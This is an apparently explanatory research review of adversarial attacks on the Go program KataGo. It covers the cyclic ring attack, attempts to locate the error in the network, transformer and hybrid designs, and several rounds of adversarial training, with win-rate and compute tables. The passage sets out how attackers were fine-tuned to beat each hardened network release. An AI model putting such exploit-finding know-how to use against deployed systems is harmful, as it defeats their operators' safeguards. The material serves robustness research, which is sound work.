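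At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out because their activations differed across the entire board between the June 2022 network and the newest version. The same channels also differed in the June 2022 network alone, between a complete ring and a broken one. Training on cyclic positions had therefore changed the activations in much the same way as breaking the ring. Layer 25 showed no comparable pattern. The channels still responded when the ring was alive, but more weakly. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, so they were not reacting to just any small change on the board.

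The study narrows down where the network responds to a ring, but it doesn't explain how the error arises. Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root cause, since other differences appear several layers earlier. The late divergence fits Wu's theory, because totals need many layers to travel round a large ring. But if the network evaluates large groups only after computing smaller features, the late divergence would fit almost any other theory equally well.

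A liberty count should matter mainly at the ring's own stones, so it does not easily explain why these channels respond across the whole board. They may instead carry an estimate of who is winning, computed after the error has occurred. The sign of their activations also depends on whose turn it is, which fits such an estimate. But the channels respond to the living ring as well, where breaking the loop should hardly affect who is ahead, so they probably also carry some information about the loop.

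A better test would be to change these channels directly and check whether KataGo then judges the ring correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest such interventions but report none. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Haoxing Du, who had studied how Leela Zero's network works internally, said she had not looked into this attack. A group working on a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress, though she expected a rough explanation of the attack would not be hard to find. No interpretability study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have provided one.

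### Replacing the convolutions

The programs known to be vulnerable to the attack were all convolutional, or probably so in the case of the closed-source ones, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. In the same comments, Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, suggested that such networks might be unable to detect large circles because the area that each point draws on grows too slowly from layer to layer. Limited reach alone is unlikely to be the problem in a 40-block network, which has far more than the 18 convolutions needed to carry information across a 19-by-19 board. The network could still be passing on the wrong information, as Wu suggests.

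Tseng and colleagues tested the suspicion by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a design first used for images. This design replaces convolution with attention. Each point can use information from every other point within a single layer, so the network does not need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour.

The project's strongest vision transformer had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days, entirely on games against itself. At 32,768 visits a move, its estimated Elo was 3877, comparable to the best professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. At 65,536 visits, it played three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, and lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after making a mistake in a complicated corner opening. It then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

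The transformer program was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack:

| Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversary, with no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| Original adversary after fine-tuning against the transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

*Vision transformer* shows four wins by the original adversary, with margins of 86.5 to 130.5 points. The transformer program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, where rings cannot be very long.

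In one published game, the fine-tuned adversary had built its inside group by move 49, and the program completed a ring around it at move 248. The program captured the inside stones at move 255, which is usually the right defence. The adversary then built a new inside group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or another design might not have it. The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution. Convolution may still play a part in KataGo's case, since two designs could learn different faulty rules that both fail on rings. The original adversary's few wins suggest that the faults at least overlap. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether transformers would do better.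 His point about memory could apply to them too, since a transformer can also learn to add up liberties without checking for repeats.

Gwern later conceded that he had probably been wrong about convolution, but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. It tends to use small inside groups on a crowded board. Wu cautioned against concluding much from this difference, because rings have a huge number of variants and an adversary is under little pressure to find another once it has one that works.

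### A hybrid that does better

Combining convolutional and transformer blocks seems to help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates the two. The paper compares a 10-block ResTNet with a 10-block convolutional network, both trained on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

The researchers tested the networks on rings using 24 positions from published games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. Each position already contained a ring, and each network played on from it 30 times against the adversary.

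| Measure | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the attack, out of 720 | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in predicting who will own the ring (mean squared error) | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Win rate against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

General playing strength cannot explain most of this improvement. ResTNet's odds of beating the KataGo networks were only about 1.3 times those of the convolutional network, while its odds of surviving the attack were about 7.6 times as high. ResTNet also predicted ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the board, with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. Both results suggest that attention helps the network with long-distance patterns.

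ResTNet still predicted the ownership of rings poorly. It predicts ownership on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so predicting 0 for every point would give an error of 1. If the researchers averaged the error over the ring's stones, as the size of the numbers suggests, ResTNet did about as well as it would have by always predicting 0. The convolutional network did much worse because it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence.

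Ju and colleagues have shown that a hybrid resists a fixed attacker better, but ResTNet's loss rate of 23.91% comes from an adversary that had not trained against it. A retrained adversary might beat ResTNet much more often. The transformer program's losses rose from 2.5% to 78% after the adversary was fine-tuned against it, even though the program was searching far more deeply by then. The ResTNet result also depends on just 24 positions, each used for 30 games.

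KataGo's own move to transformers in August 2026 could provide a much stronger test. In its announcement *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the new networks. The announcement gives no results for ring-shaped groups, and no published test seems to cover them yet.

### Too few rings to learn from

Wu estimates that large rings that are not safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A counting rule that fails on rings would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one.

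KataGo's June 2022 network learned from 56.6 million games, so even if only 0.05% of them had a large ring, that would be about 28,000 games. Their effect on training would still be tiny compared with that of all the ordinary groups. Wu's explanation gained support when KataGo began training on more cyclic positions, because its judgement of many of them improved markedly within two months. A convolutional network can evidently learn to judge many rings correctly if it sees enough of them.

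Tseng and colleagues put more weight on self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side knows how to exploit a ring, neither has a reason to build one, and the program doesn't lose games by misjudging them. They suggest that a program trained this way can settle into a way of judging groups that works well against itself but fails badly on rings.

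This probably explains why KataGo's training did not correct the error, but the ResTNet experiment suggests that the error can arise without self-play. The convolutional network in that experiment was trained on human games and still lost 70% of its games from ring positions. Some of those losses may reflect its weaker play, but its ownership errors show that it also misjudged the rings. Human and self-play games both contain very few large rings, so the shortage of examples is the better-supported explanation.

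A few examples do not seem to be enough, because the network generalises poorly from one ring to another. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu says that even ordinary races to capture come in a huge number of forms, with different eye sizes, shared and outside liberties, ko fights, and sometimes three or four groups at once. Each of these forms can also occur with a ring. People can apply one idea to all these cases, but the network seems to need examples of many of them. Wu also says that researchers are "not entirely sure" why neural networks make this mistake by default.

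### Whether the danger is simply too far ahead

In 2024, after Tseng and colleagues published new attacks on hardened programs, Gwern suggested that some of the attacks might exploit a search horizon. The adversary would keep the disaster too many moves ahead for the raw network to detect. The network would then rate the critical moves so low that the search would need an extremely large number of visits to find the danger.

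Gwern had in mind the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, and a later attack that leaves many stones in atari. Wu replied that the atari attack was another cyclic attack and that the gift attack was not a horizon effect. The gift goes wrong within two or three moves, but neither the policy output nor the value output reflects this. Wu found that the raw outputs did not change when the superko rule was in force, even though that rule decides these positions. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters. As with rings, the network seems to have learned something that is nearly always true and to apply it in a rare case where it is false.

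The evidence on rings also suggests that the horizon effect is not the original cause. KataGo failed to see that the adversary could capture some rings in three moves, though it handles much longer sequences elsewhere on the board. In the hand-built pair of positions, the capture is equally far away on both boards, yet the network's evaluation changes when the loop closes. The distance to the capture mainly affects whether search can correct the error.

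## How did the attack and its win rate change across KataGo's network releases?

KataGo has trained on ring-shaped groups since December 2022, and its later networks rarely lose to the original adversary. Researchers still beat every hardened KataGo release they attacked, by training the adversary further until it found a ring that the new network misevaluated. The latest network they beat dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a trained attack on a newer one.

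### Rings in the training games

In mid-December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's public training run so that about 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo plays both sides and learns from the result in the usual way. Because the adversary does not play in these games, they take about as much compute as ordinary self-play, but someone who understands the attack has to compose the positions.

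Ordinary self-play rarely puts a large ring in danger. When a game starts with the ring already on the board, the capture may be only a few moves away, so KataGo's search has a fair chance of finding it. The value output is then trained on a game in which the ring was captured.

If the training set contained only doomed rings, the network could fit it by treating every ring as dead. Wu also used contrastive examples, which are similar positions with different correct answers. One board might show a ring that loses the race against the stones inside it by a single move, while the other gives the ring one more liberty, so it wins. The boards differ by a stone or two, and the network can get both right only if its output depends on the liberties.

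Wu added rings to KataGo's training using an existing method, which was to start some self-play games from custom positions that KataGo would seldom reach by itself. By late 2023, about 14% of self-play games started from such positions, including a notoriously difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger. Only 0.08% of games started from positions with rings, but Wu estimated that rings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so the addition nearly doubled their frequency.

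The share of games involving rings grew as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged and Wu added them. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, written about two months after the change, he already put the share at a few tenths of a per cent. *Early adversarial training*, a results page on the research project's website, gives about 0.1%. The difference matters little for the program's strength, since well over 99% of the games had nothing to do with rings on either figure.

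A few thousand games from well-chosen positions were apparently enough to stop an attack that had beaten KataGo almost every time. KataGo's training data grew by about 266 million rows between December 2022 and May 2023. At the run's earlier average of 51 rows a game, that is about 5.2 million games, of which 0.08% would be roughly 4,200 and 0.3% roughly 16,000.

### The May 2023 network

The last network before the change, b60c320-s6729m from December 2022, lost all 50 games against the original adversary at 200 visits.

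Its 6.7 billion training steps are fewer than the June 2022 network's 11.8 billion because KataGo trains networks of different sizes, and each size has its own step count. All sizes train on the same growing pool of games, so the size of the pool is a better guide to a network's age. The pool held 2.90 billion rows in June 2022, 3.06 billion in December 2022, 3.32 billion in May 2023, 3.93 billion in December 2023 and 4.32 billion in May 2024.

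The May 2023 network, b60c320-s7702m, has the same size and design as the December 2022 network but had five more months of training with seeded games, so the two provide the cleanest before-and-after comparison available. Wang and colleagues report that the original adversary won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) against the new network without search, and none of 50 when the network used 32 visits. The win rate declined gradually, falling dramatically only after several hundred million training steps.

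The adversary's zero wins in 50 games at 32 visits are only weak evidence of how much the search contributed. If its true win rate were still 5.8%, it would lose 50 in a row about one time in 20. The result is strong evidence that the seeding helped, because a network of the same size had lost 50 out of 50 games with six times as much search.

Search probably contributed. Training only has to raise the probability of the saving move enough for a modest search to reach it, even if the raw network still misjudges some rings.

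*Early adversarial training* shows a few of the remaining games. The adversary's winning margins were 69.5 to 135.5 points, as before, but its losses were huge. KataGo won one game by 367.5 points, which means it ended up with all 361 points on the board as well as the komi.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against hardened networks. This took 168 million steps and 1,154.9 GPU-days, about half as much compute as the original run. The new adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%, 95% interval 42% to 52%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 (17.5%, 95% interval 7% to 33%) at 100,000 visits.

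The attack still won by capturing a ring, but it now built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Wu had based his first positions on the original adversary's games, so a ring elsewhere may have been less familiar to the network. This explanation is a guess, because the inside group and the surrounding stones could have changed too, and nobody has tested the location separately.

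Fine-tuning also made the adversary weaker against the June 2022 network. The original adversary had beaten that network in nearly every game at ordinary search budgets, but the fine-tuned version won only 56%. It had specialized in a different victim, so fine-tuning probably doesn't just make the attack stronger.

The hardened network also took more compute to beat. Starting from random weights, the original adversary had reached a 64.6% win rate against the protected June 2022 network at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary started with a working attack and used over 50% more compute than the original, but reached 47% against the hardened network. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. This was a reasonable hope in mid-2023, but the next two networks did not fulfill it.

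### The December 2023 network

By the end of 2023, KataGo's strongest networks used a new design, b18c384, which is still convolutional but has 18 blocks of a more complex kind. These networks have about 26 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the June 2022 network. They need a similar amount of computation to evaluate a position, and play better for the same total computation. The December 2023 network, b18c384nbt-s8527m, had also received 3.3 times as much training with seeded games as the May 2023 network, measured in rows of data.

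The adversary fine-tuned against the 60-block network also worked on KataGo's new 18-block design, so Tseng and colleagues used it as the starting point for the next adversary. They trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, first against an August 2023 network playing without search, then against newer releases as they came out over the following months. They named the result the continuous adversary after this schedule.

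The continuous adversary's last training opponent dated from 11 December 2023, slightly before the network it was tested on, so it never trained against the exact network it beat. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

This adversary builds almost the same position every time. Inside the ring, stones of the two colours cut one another off in a pattern that *Positional adversarial training* calls a double cut. In one published game at 65,536 visits, the adversary marked out a large group in the centre by about move 65, and KataGo had loosely surrounded it by move 98. The double cut was complete at move 122. KataGo could still have connected its ring to safety at move 210, but it played elsewhere. The adversary captured the ring at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

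Heat maps of many such games also show that the ring and the stones inside it vary much less in position and shape than they did in the original adversary's games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded training had reduced the range of rings that KataGo misjudges, so the adversary had fewer that worked.

Other results suggest that a wider range of rings worked on this network than this adversary used. A later adversary with a much bigger ring won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with the continuous adversary's 27%, although it had trained against a different network. Another adversary, from the team's experiment with repeated rounds of attack and defence, makes rings with a small, compact group inside. It had trained only against hardened versions of the June 2022 network, but it still won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at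 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. At least three distinct kinds of ring therefore worked on this network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary settled by chance on a narrow pattern that was hard to improve, and this explanation fits the evidence better.

The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The adversary was fine-tuned for about 1,700 GPU-days, starting from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet build rings. Its win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. It won no games against the June 2022 network, even at four visits, though Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

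### The May 2024 network

The researchers told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, b18c384nbt-s9997m, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. KataGo had taken longer to learn to resist the original adversary a year earlier.

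Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and fine-tuned it directly against the new network, starting at 16 visits and doubling the number each time the adversary won often enough. After 213 million steps and 293 GPU-days, the fine-tuned adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The network the attack beat had received 4.7 times as much seeded training as the May 2023 network, yet the fine-tuning took about a quarter as much compute. Most of the team's training ran on Nvidia A6000 cards, each about 1.7 times as fast as a V100. Eight of them would take about three weeks to do 293 V100 GPU-days of work. The researchers stopped the run while the win rate was still rising because games against deeper search had begun to take too much compute to generate.

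The low compute requirement depends on starting from an earlier adversary. Including the training it inherited, the new adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the 41,511 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the May 2024 network. Training from random weights might take 3,671 GPU-days or more, but anyone who already has the earlier adversary needs less than 1% of KataGo's training compute.

The big adversary is named for its rings, which are larger than the original ones and oblong. It builds them slowly, as a published game at 65,536 visits shows. By move 23 it had a wide, loose framework facing the centre, and it filled out the inside group up to move 63. For more than 50 moves after that, it alternated between playing near the future ring and on the right side of the board. It began surrounding the ring in earnest around move 129, connecting some of its own stones along the way so that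 the surrounding groups had plenty of liberties.

KataGo closed the ring at move 198, and in this game it could no longer save the ring after that move. The adversary captured the ring 35 moves later, at move 233, and won by 120.5 points. In the continuous adversary's game, the capture came only seven moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. The extra liberties on the surrounding groups probably account for some of the longer gap, but these are single games, and part of the gap comes from KataGo's failed attempts to capture surrounding stones.

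A human player would hardly care about the difference between these rings, since capturing the stones inside works against all of them. KataGo had learned to handle some versions of the position but still failed at others that call for the same defence.

### Which search budget the 92% refers to

According to the introduction to Tseng and colleagues' paper, fine-tuning brought the original adversary's win rate against a hardened KataGo from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence. The sentence with this figure doesn't include the network or the number of visits.

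It cannot mean 4,096 visits, because no adversary in the paper won more than 75% against a hardened KataGo release at that budget. The 8% helps to identify the network. The last network before the seeding cost an estimated 23,099 GPU-days and the May 2024 network 41,511, so KataGo spent 18,412 on training with rings in the mix. Getting from the original adversary (2,223 GPU-days) to the big adversary (3,671) took 1,448. The share is

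$$
\frac{3{,}671 - 2{,}223}{41{,}511 - 23{,}099} = \frac{1{,}448}{18{,}412} \approx 7.9\%
$$

The same calculation for the continuous adversary and the December 2023 network gives

$$
\frac{4{,}476 - 2{,}223}{33{,}482 - 23{,}099} = \frac{2{,}253}{10{,}383} \approx 21.7\%
$$

So the 92% is almost certainly the big adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network. The most likely budget is 512 visits, because the big adversary had to win 90% of its training games at that budget before moving on to 1,024, and the paper uses 512 for most of its other results with moderate search. An appendix also lists a 91% win rate for the continuous adversary against the December 2023 network without giving the budget, and 512 visits is the best guess there too.

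At 512 visits, KataGo is still far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that both 18-block networks are superhuman from about 64 visits. The 92% win rate was therefore achieved against a superhuman opponent, but the figure to compare with the original adversary's 97% at 4,096 visits is 75%.

### Why the win rates do not form a trend

The table lists the main results and includes the June 2022 network for comparison. Every adversary used 600 visits per move. A dash means the win rate was published without the number of games.

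| KataGo network | Date | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b40c256-s11841m | June 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| b60c320-s6729m | December 2022 | original | 200 | 100% | 50 |
| b60c320-s7702m | May 2023 | original | 1 | 5.8% | 2,050 |
| b60c320-s7702m | May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% | 50 |
| b60c320-s7702m | May 2023 | first fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% | 400 |
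| b60c320-s7702m | May 2023 | first fine-tuned | 100,000 | 17.5% | 40 |
| b18c384nbt-s8527m | December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | – |
| b18c384nbt-s8527m | December 2023 | continuous | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| b18c384nbt-s8527m | December 2023 | continuous | 65,536 | 27% | – |
| b18c384nbt-s8527m | December 2023 | big | 65,536 | 35% | – |
| b18c384nbt-s9997m | May 2024 | gift | 512 | 0% | 200 |
| b18c384nbt-s9997m | May 2024 | continuous | 4,096 | 3% | – |
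| b18c384nbt-s9997m | May 2024 | big | 4,096 | 75% | – |
| b18c384nbt-s9997m | May 2024 | big | 65,536 | 56% | – |

The best win rates at 4,096 visits against each network in turn were 97%, 47%, 65% and 75%. Four different adversaries produced these figures, and the researchers stopped training them at different points and for different reasons, so the figures are weak evidence that the seeding worked at first and then wore off. The 75% would probably have been higher with another month of computing. Like the original win rates, each figure is a minimum, and it can rise because somebody searched harder or had better luck.

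Luck seems to matter a lot in how well an adversary performs. The continuous adversary had 1,098 GPU-days of fine-tuning and the big adversary had 293, from the same starting point. Yet the big adversary did better at 65,536 visits, even against the network the continuous adversary had been targeting. Tseng and colleagues attribute the continuous adversary's weaker result to its long training schedule and the narrow pattern it happened to find. They do not think the December 2023 network was harder to exploit than its successor.

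Keeping the adversary fixed while changing the network gives a fairer but narrower comparison. The original adversary went from 50 wins in 50 games to none in 50, and the continuous adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, so seeding evidently works against an attack that stays the same. The big adversary's win rate rose from 35% against the December 2023 network to 56% against the newer one at the same budget. An adversary's win rate depends heavily on which network it trained against, and the big adversary had trained against the newer one, so the increase doesn't mean KataGo got worse.

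Different search budgets also make these win rates misleading to compare directly. The continuous adversary's 65% was measured at 4,096 visits, and the big adversary's 56% at 65,536. At 65,536 visits, the continuous adversary won only 27% of games against its own target.

The adversaries also lose ground to search at different speeds. If an adversary's odds of winning (wins divided by losses) are *o₁* at one budget and *o₂* after *d* doublings, each doubling divides its odds by an average of

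$$
\left(\frac{o_1}{o_2}\right)^{1/d}
$$

For the big adversary between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, *d* is 4 and the odds fall from 3 to 1.27, so the factor is about 1.24. Over the same range, the factor for the continuous adversary is about 1.50. For the first fine-tuned adversary it is 1.36 between 4,096 and 100,000 visits, and for the original it is 1.26 between 4,096 and ten million. These values are rough, especially where one of the win rates is based on only 40 or 50 games.

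Doubling the search budget helps far more against an ordinary opponent. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of 148 Elo points per doubling, which would divide the opponent's odds of winning by about 2.3, although the gain shrinks at large budgets. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the hardened networks needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves with a fixed budget. The gift adversary held up much less well against search, so search is a fairly good defence against it.

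The December 2023 network plays better than the June 2022 network with the same number of visits, so a player using 4,096 visits is stronger in the later rows of the table.

The compute needed to train a successful attack would be a more comparable measure. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than its victim. For a win rate of one half, this is at most the compute used to train KataGo itself, because a copy of KataGo wins half its games against KataGo. Experiments can only lower that upper bound. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the big adversary lowers it to 9% of KataGo's training compute. No published adversary won half its games against the December 2023 network at that number of visits, so the bound for that network stays at 100%. This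 difference doesn't show that the older network is eleven times as robust, because the researchers had moved on to a newer target.

### Networks released since May 2024

In May 2024, KataGo also began releasing networks of a larger size, b28c512, which are stronger than the ones the researchers attacked. Tseng and colleagues left them alone for a practical reason. Their adversary runs on a modified copy of KataGo, and supporting the larger networks would have meant merging in a newer version of the program. The larger networks also make training games more expensive. If their blocks have the same design as the 18-block ones, evaluating a position takes about

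$$
\frac{28 \times 512^2}{18 \times 384^2} \approx 2.8
$$

times as much arithmetic.

No published study seems to have trained an adversary against a b28c512 network, or against the transformer networks that KataGo introduced in August 2026. The attack's win rate against current KataGo is therefore unknown. The 3% and 0% in the table cannot be used to estimate it, because they come from old attacks that Wu had already added to the training data.

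A new version of KataGo is also easy to confuse with a new network. KataGo's release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list bug fixes and better support for Apple's graphics hardware, and refer users to a separate site for the latest networks. KaTrain, a free program for playing against KataGo and reviewing games with it, now comes with version 1.18.1 of the KataGo engine. Neither version number identifies the network a user is running. Someone with an up-to-date program and an old network file could still lose to the 2022 attack.

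Wu has been cautious in his claims about the defence. He titled a 2023 Reddit post "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". In the interview that Go Magic adapted, he says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, and that adding examples by hand "mostly works okay". He still calls the underlying problem unsolved and expects some positions with large enough rings to keep defeating the network.

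The researchers attacked three KataGo releases that had trained on cyclic-group positions, from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, and found a cyclic-group attack that worked against each. Neither the change from 60-block to 18-block networks nor a fivefold increase in training on seeded positions prevented this. The current networks are larger, and if KataGo's training still includes the seeded positions, they have had two more years of training on cyclic groups. A new attack could therefore require much more compute, but it is unlikely to be impossible, given that the last one took 293 GPU-days.

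A researcher could find this out with existing methods by fine-tuning the big adversary against a current network, starting from a low search budget and increasing it, then reporting the win rate at 4,096 and 65,536 visits and the compute used. The main obstacle, which stopped Tseng and colleagues in 2024, is getting the attack code to run with a newer version of KataGo.

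## Does repeated training against new attackers close the hole?

KataGo's developer added new ring positions only after someone found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this cycle of attack and defense by training a victim to resist an adversary, then an adversary to beat the new victim, and so on. After nine rounds of this iterated adversarial training, the victim could beat every adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary still won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits.

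### How a round worked

The first victim started from the June 2022 network and trained against the original adversary. In each round, 82% of the victim's games were self-play and 18% were against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. When the victim's win rate levelled off, the team froze the victim and fine-tuned the adversary against it. The next victim then trained against the resulting adversary.

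The self-play games were there to preserve the victim's ordinary Go. In preliminary tests, the team tried mixtures in which self-play supplied between 25% and 99% of the training data. At 80% or less, the network often became much weaker against a copy of its old self, and at 95% or more it was slower to learn to resist the adversary. They settled on 90%. A self-play game yields about twice as much policy data as a game against the adversary, because the victim learns from both sides' moves, so 82% of the games supply

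$$
\frac{0.82 \times 2}{0.82 \times 2 + 0.18} \approx 90\%
$$

of the data.

Almost one in five games in this training was a full game against the adversary, whereas KataGo's seeded training never involves the adversary. The victim learns less from each game because it has to play until a ring appears, but nobody has to compose starting positions.

### Nine rounds

The adversaries kept finding rings that worked, although the rings changed from round to round. The table lists the GPU-days each round took and the largest search budget the adversary faced in training.

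| Round | Victim's training | Adversary's training | Most victim visits | What the adversary built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | small living group inside the ring |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | very large inside group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | small inside group at the edge of its own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | similar, with a larger ring |
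| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | similar to round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | inside group with kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | inside group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | diamond of four stones inside the ring |

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, but rarely reached 100%. The first victim levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the team trained it for another 47 in the hope of a perfect record. In the ninth round, the victim's win rate stayed around 97% at 300 visits, while at eight visits it rose from 49% to 74%. The remaining losses are odd because the adversary plays ordinary Go so badly that a strong program that had learned to avoid the trap should almost never lose to it.

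Each victim's training data included the games from all previous rounds, and with at least 16 visits it generally still beat all the earlier adversaries.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues report a 90% win rate in their paper's introduction without stating the search budget, which must be smaller, probably 256 or 512 visits. Between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, each doubling of the victim's search divided the adversary's odds of winning by only about 1.19, a smaller effect than search had against any attacker in the previous section.

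In a published game at 65,536 visits, the adversary completed its diamond at move 39, and the victim had formed a ring around it by move 80. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring from outside while letting it grow. It completed the encirclement at move 193, when the ring was already lost, and captured the ring at move 231.

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues doubt that this shows the defence starting to win, because the ninth adversary beats all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits. They think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. If so, several victims trained against poor opponents, and the nine rounds tested the defence less thoroughly than nine rounds with stronger adversaries would have.

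### Attackers that had not seen the earlier rounds

The ninth adversary built on its predecessors' training against eight earlier victims, an advantage an outside attacker would lack. The team therefore trained two more attackers against only the finished victim. The atari adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet build rings, and the stall adversary started from the final version of the original.

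| Attacker | Total GPU-days | Share of victim's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall adversary | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |

The totals include the training each attacker inherited. The victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days also includes the first eight rounds of attacks and the original adversary, because its defence depended on them. Someone who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only the last 1,005 GPU-days.

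The atari adversary leaves many of its stones in atari and gets the victim to build bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones separated by a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner plays on the other and stays connected. This is normally a strong shape, but each connection can use up liberties. In one published game, the victim made its first bamboo joint at move 24 and had a large ring by move 102. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring, then began threatening to split the joints at move 217. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, made its fatal mistake at move 222, and lost the whole ring on the next move. Capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari would have saved the ring.

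The stall adversary passes for its first few moves. In one game it placed its first stone at move 9, then built a ring much like the original adversary's. The purpose of the passing is unclear. When the victim is White, it could pass in reply and win on komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with it off would have produced another cyclic attack.

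Both attackers used 600 visits a move, slightly more than a victim using 512, but the extra search doesn't explain their wins. The stall adversary won just as often with 64 visits, and the atari adversary won 13% of its games with no search.

The nine rounds of training seem to have given little protection at modest visit counts. After 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended June 2022 network. The difference is large at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended network, while the two new attackers won 4% and 5% against the hardened one and had stopped improving.

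A plateau is weak evidence that no better attack exists, because the original adversary also stalled for a long time before it suddenly improved against deep search. The hardened victim still has weaknesses at high visit counts, since the ninth adversary works against it at 65,536 visits despite never training against more than 512. The experiment doesn't show how much compute an outsider would need to find one.

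The stall adversary started from an attack that already coped with deep search, so the team expected it to cope better than it did. The big adversary from the previous section had a similar start and did cope with deep search. The starting point also mattered when the team tried to train the June 2022 network itself to attack an identical copy. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

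### Different rings, the same kind of attack

The differences between variants hardly matter to a human defender, as with the rings that beat KataGo's official networks, but each new variant can defeat a victim that has learned to handle the last one.

Wu, who counts the atari attack as cyclic too, listed some of the ways in which these positions can vary. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. Its connections may be solid or loose, and there may or may not be a ko. Those five features alone allow

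$$
3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 108
$$

combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the number of liberties each group has. Many of these will overlap in practice, and a network doesn't need a separate lesson for each. But nine adversaries, each repeating roughly one pattern, would cover only a small part of the range.

Some protection carries over to unfamiliar cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues tested the victims against the continuous adversary, which had trained on KataGo's official networks and was new to all of the victims. The victims improved against it over the first four rounds and then levelled off. It won only 5% of its games against the ninth victim. Iterated training therefore taught the victims more than a list of memorised positions, but the gains stopped well before the victims were safe.

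### The cost in ordinary playing strength

The hardened victim is slightly weaker at ordinary Go. With both networks at 4,096 visits, its estimated rating is 5017, which is 107 Elo points below the June 2022 network. That is more than 1,000 points above the best human. When the two networks played each other at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of the games, which implies a gap of about 115 points.

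It is hard to say how much of this loss comes from the games against the adversary, because the team also simplified the code by switching off several features of KataGo's normal self-play, including handicap games and variable komi, and by training under one set of rules. A more careful run might lose less strength. For someone who cares mainly about robustness, 107 points would be a small loss if the defence worked.

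### Why finding attacks is the bottleneck

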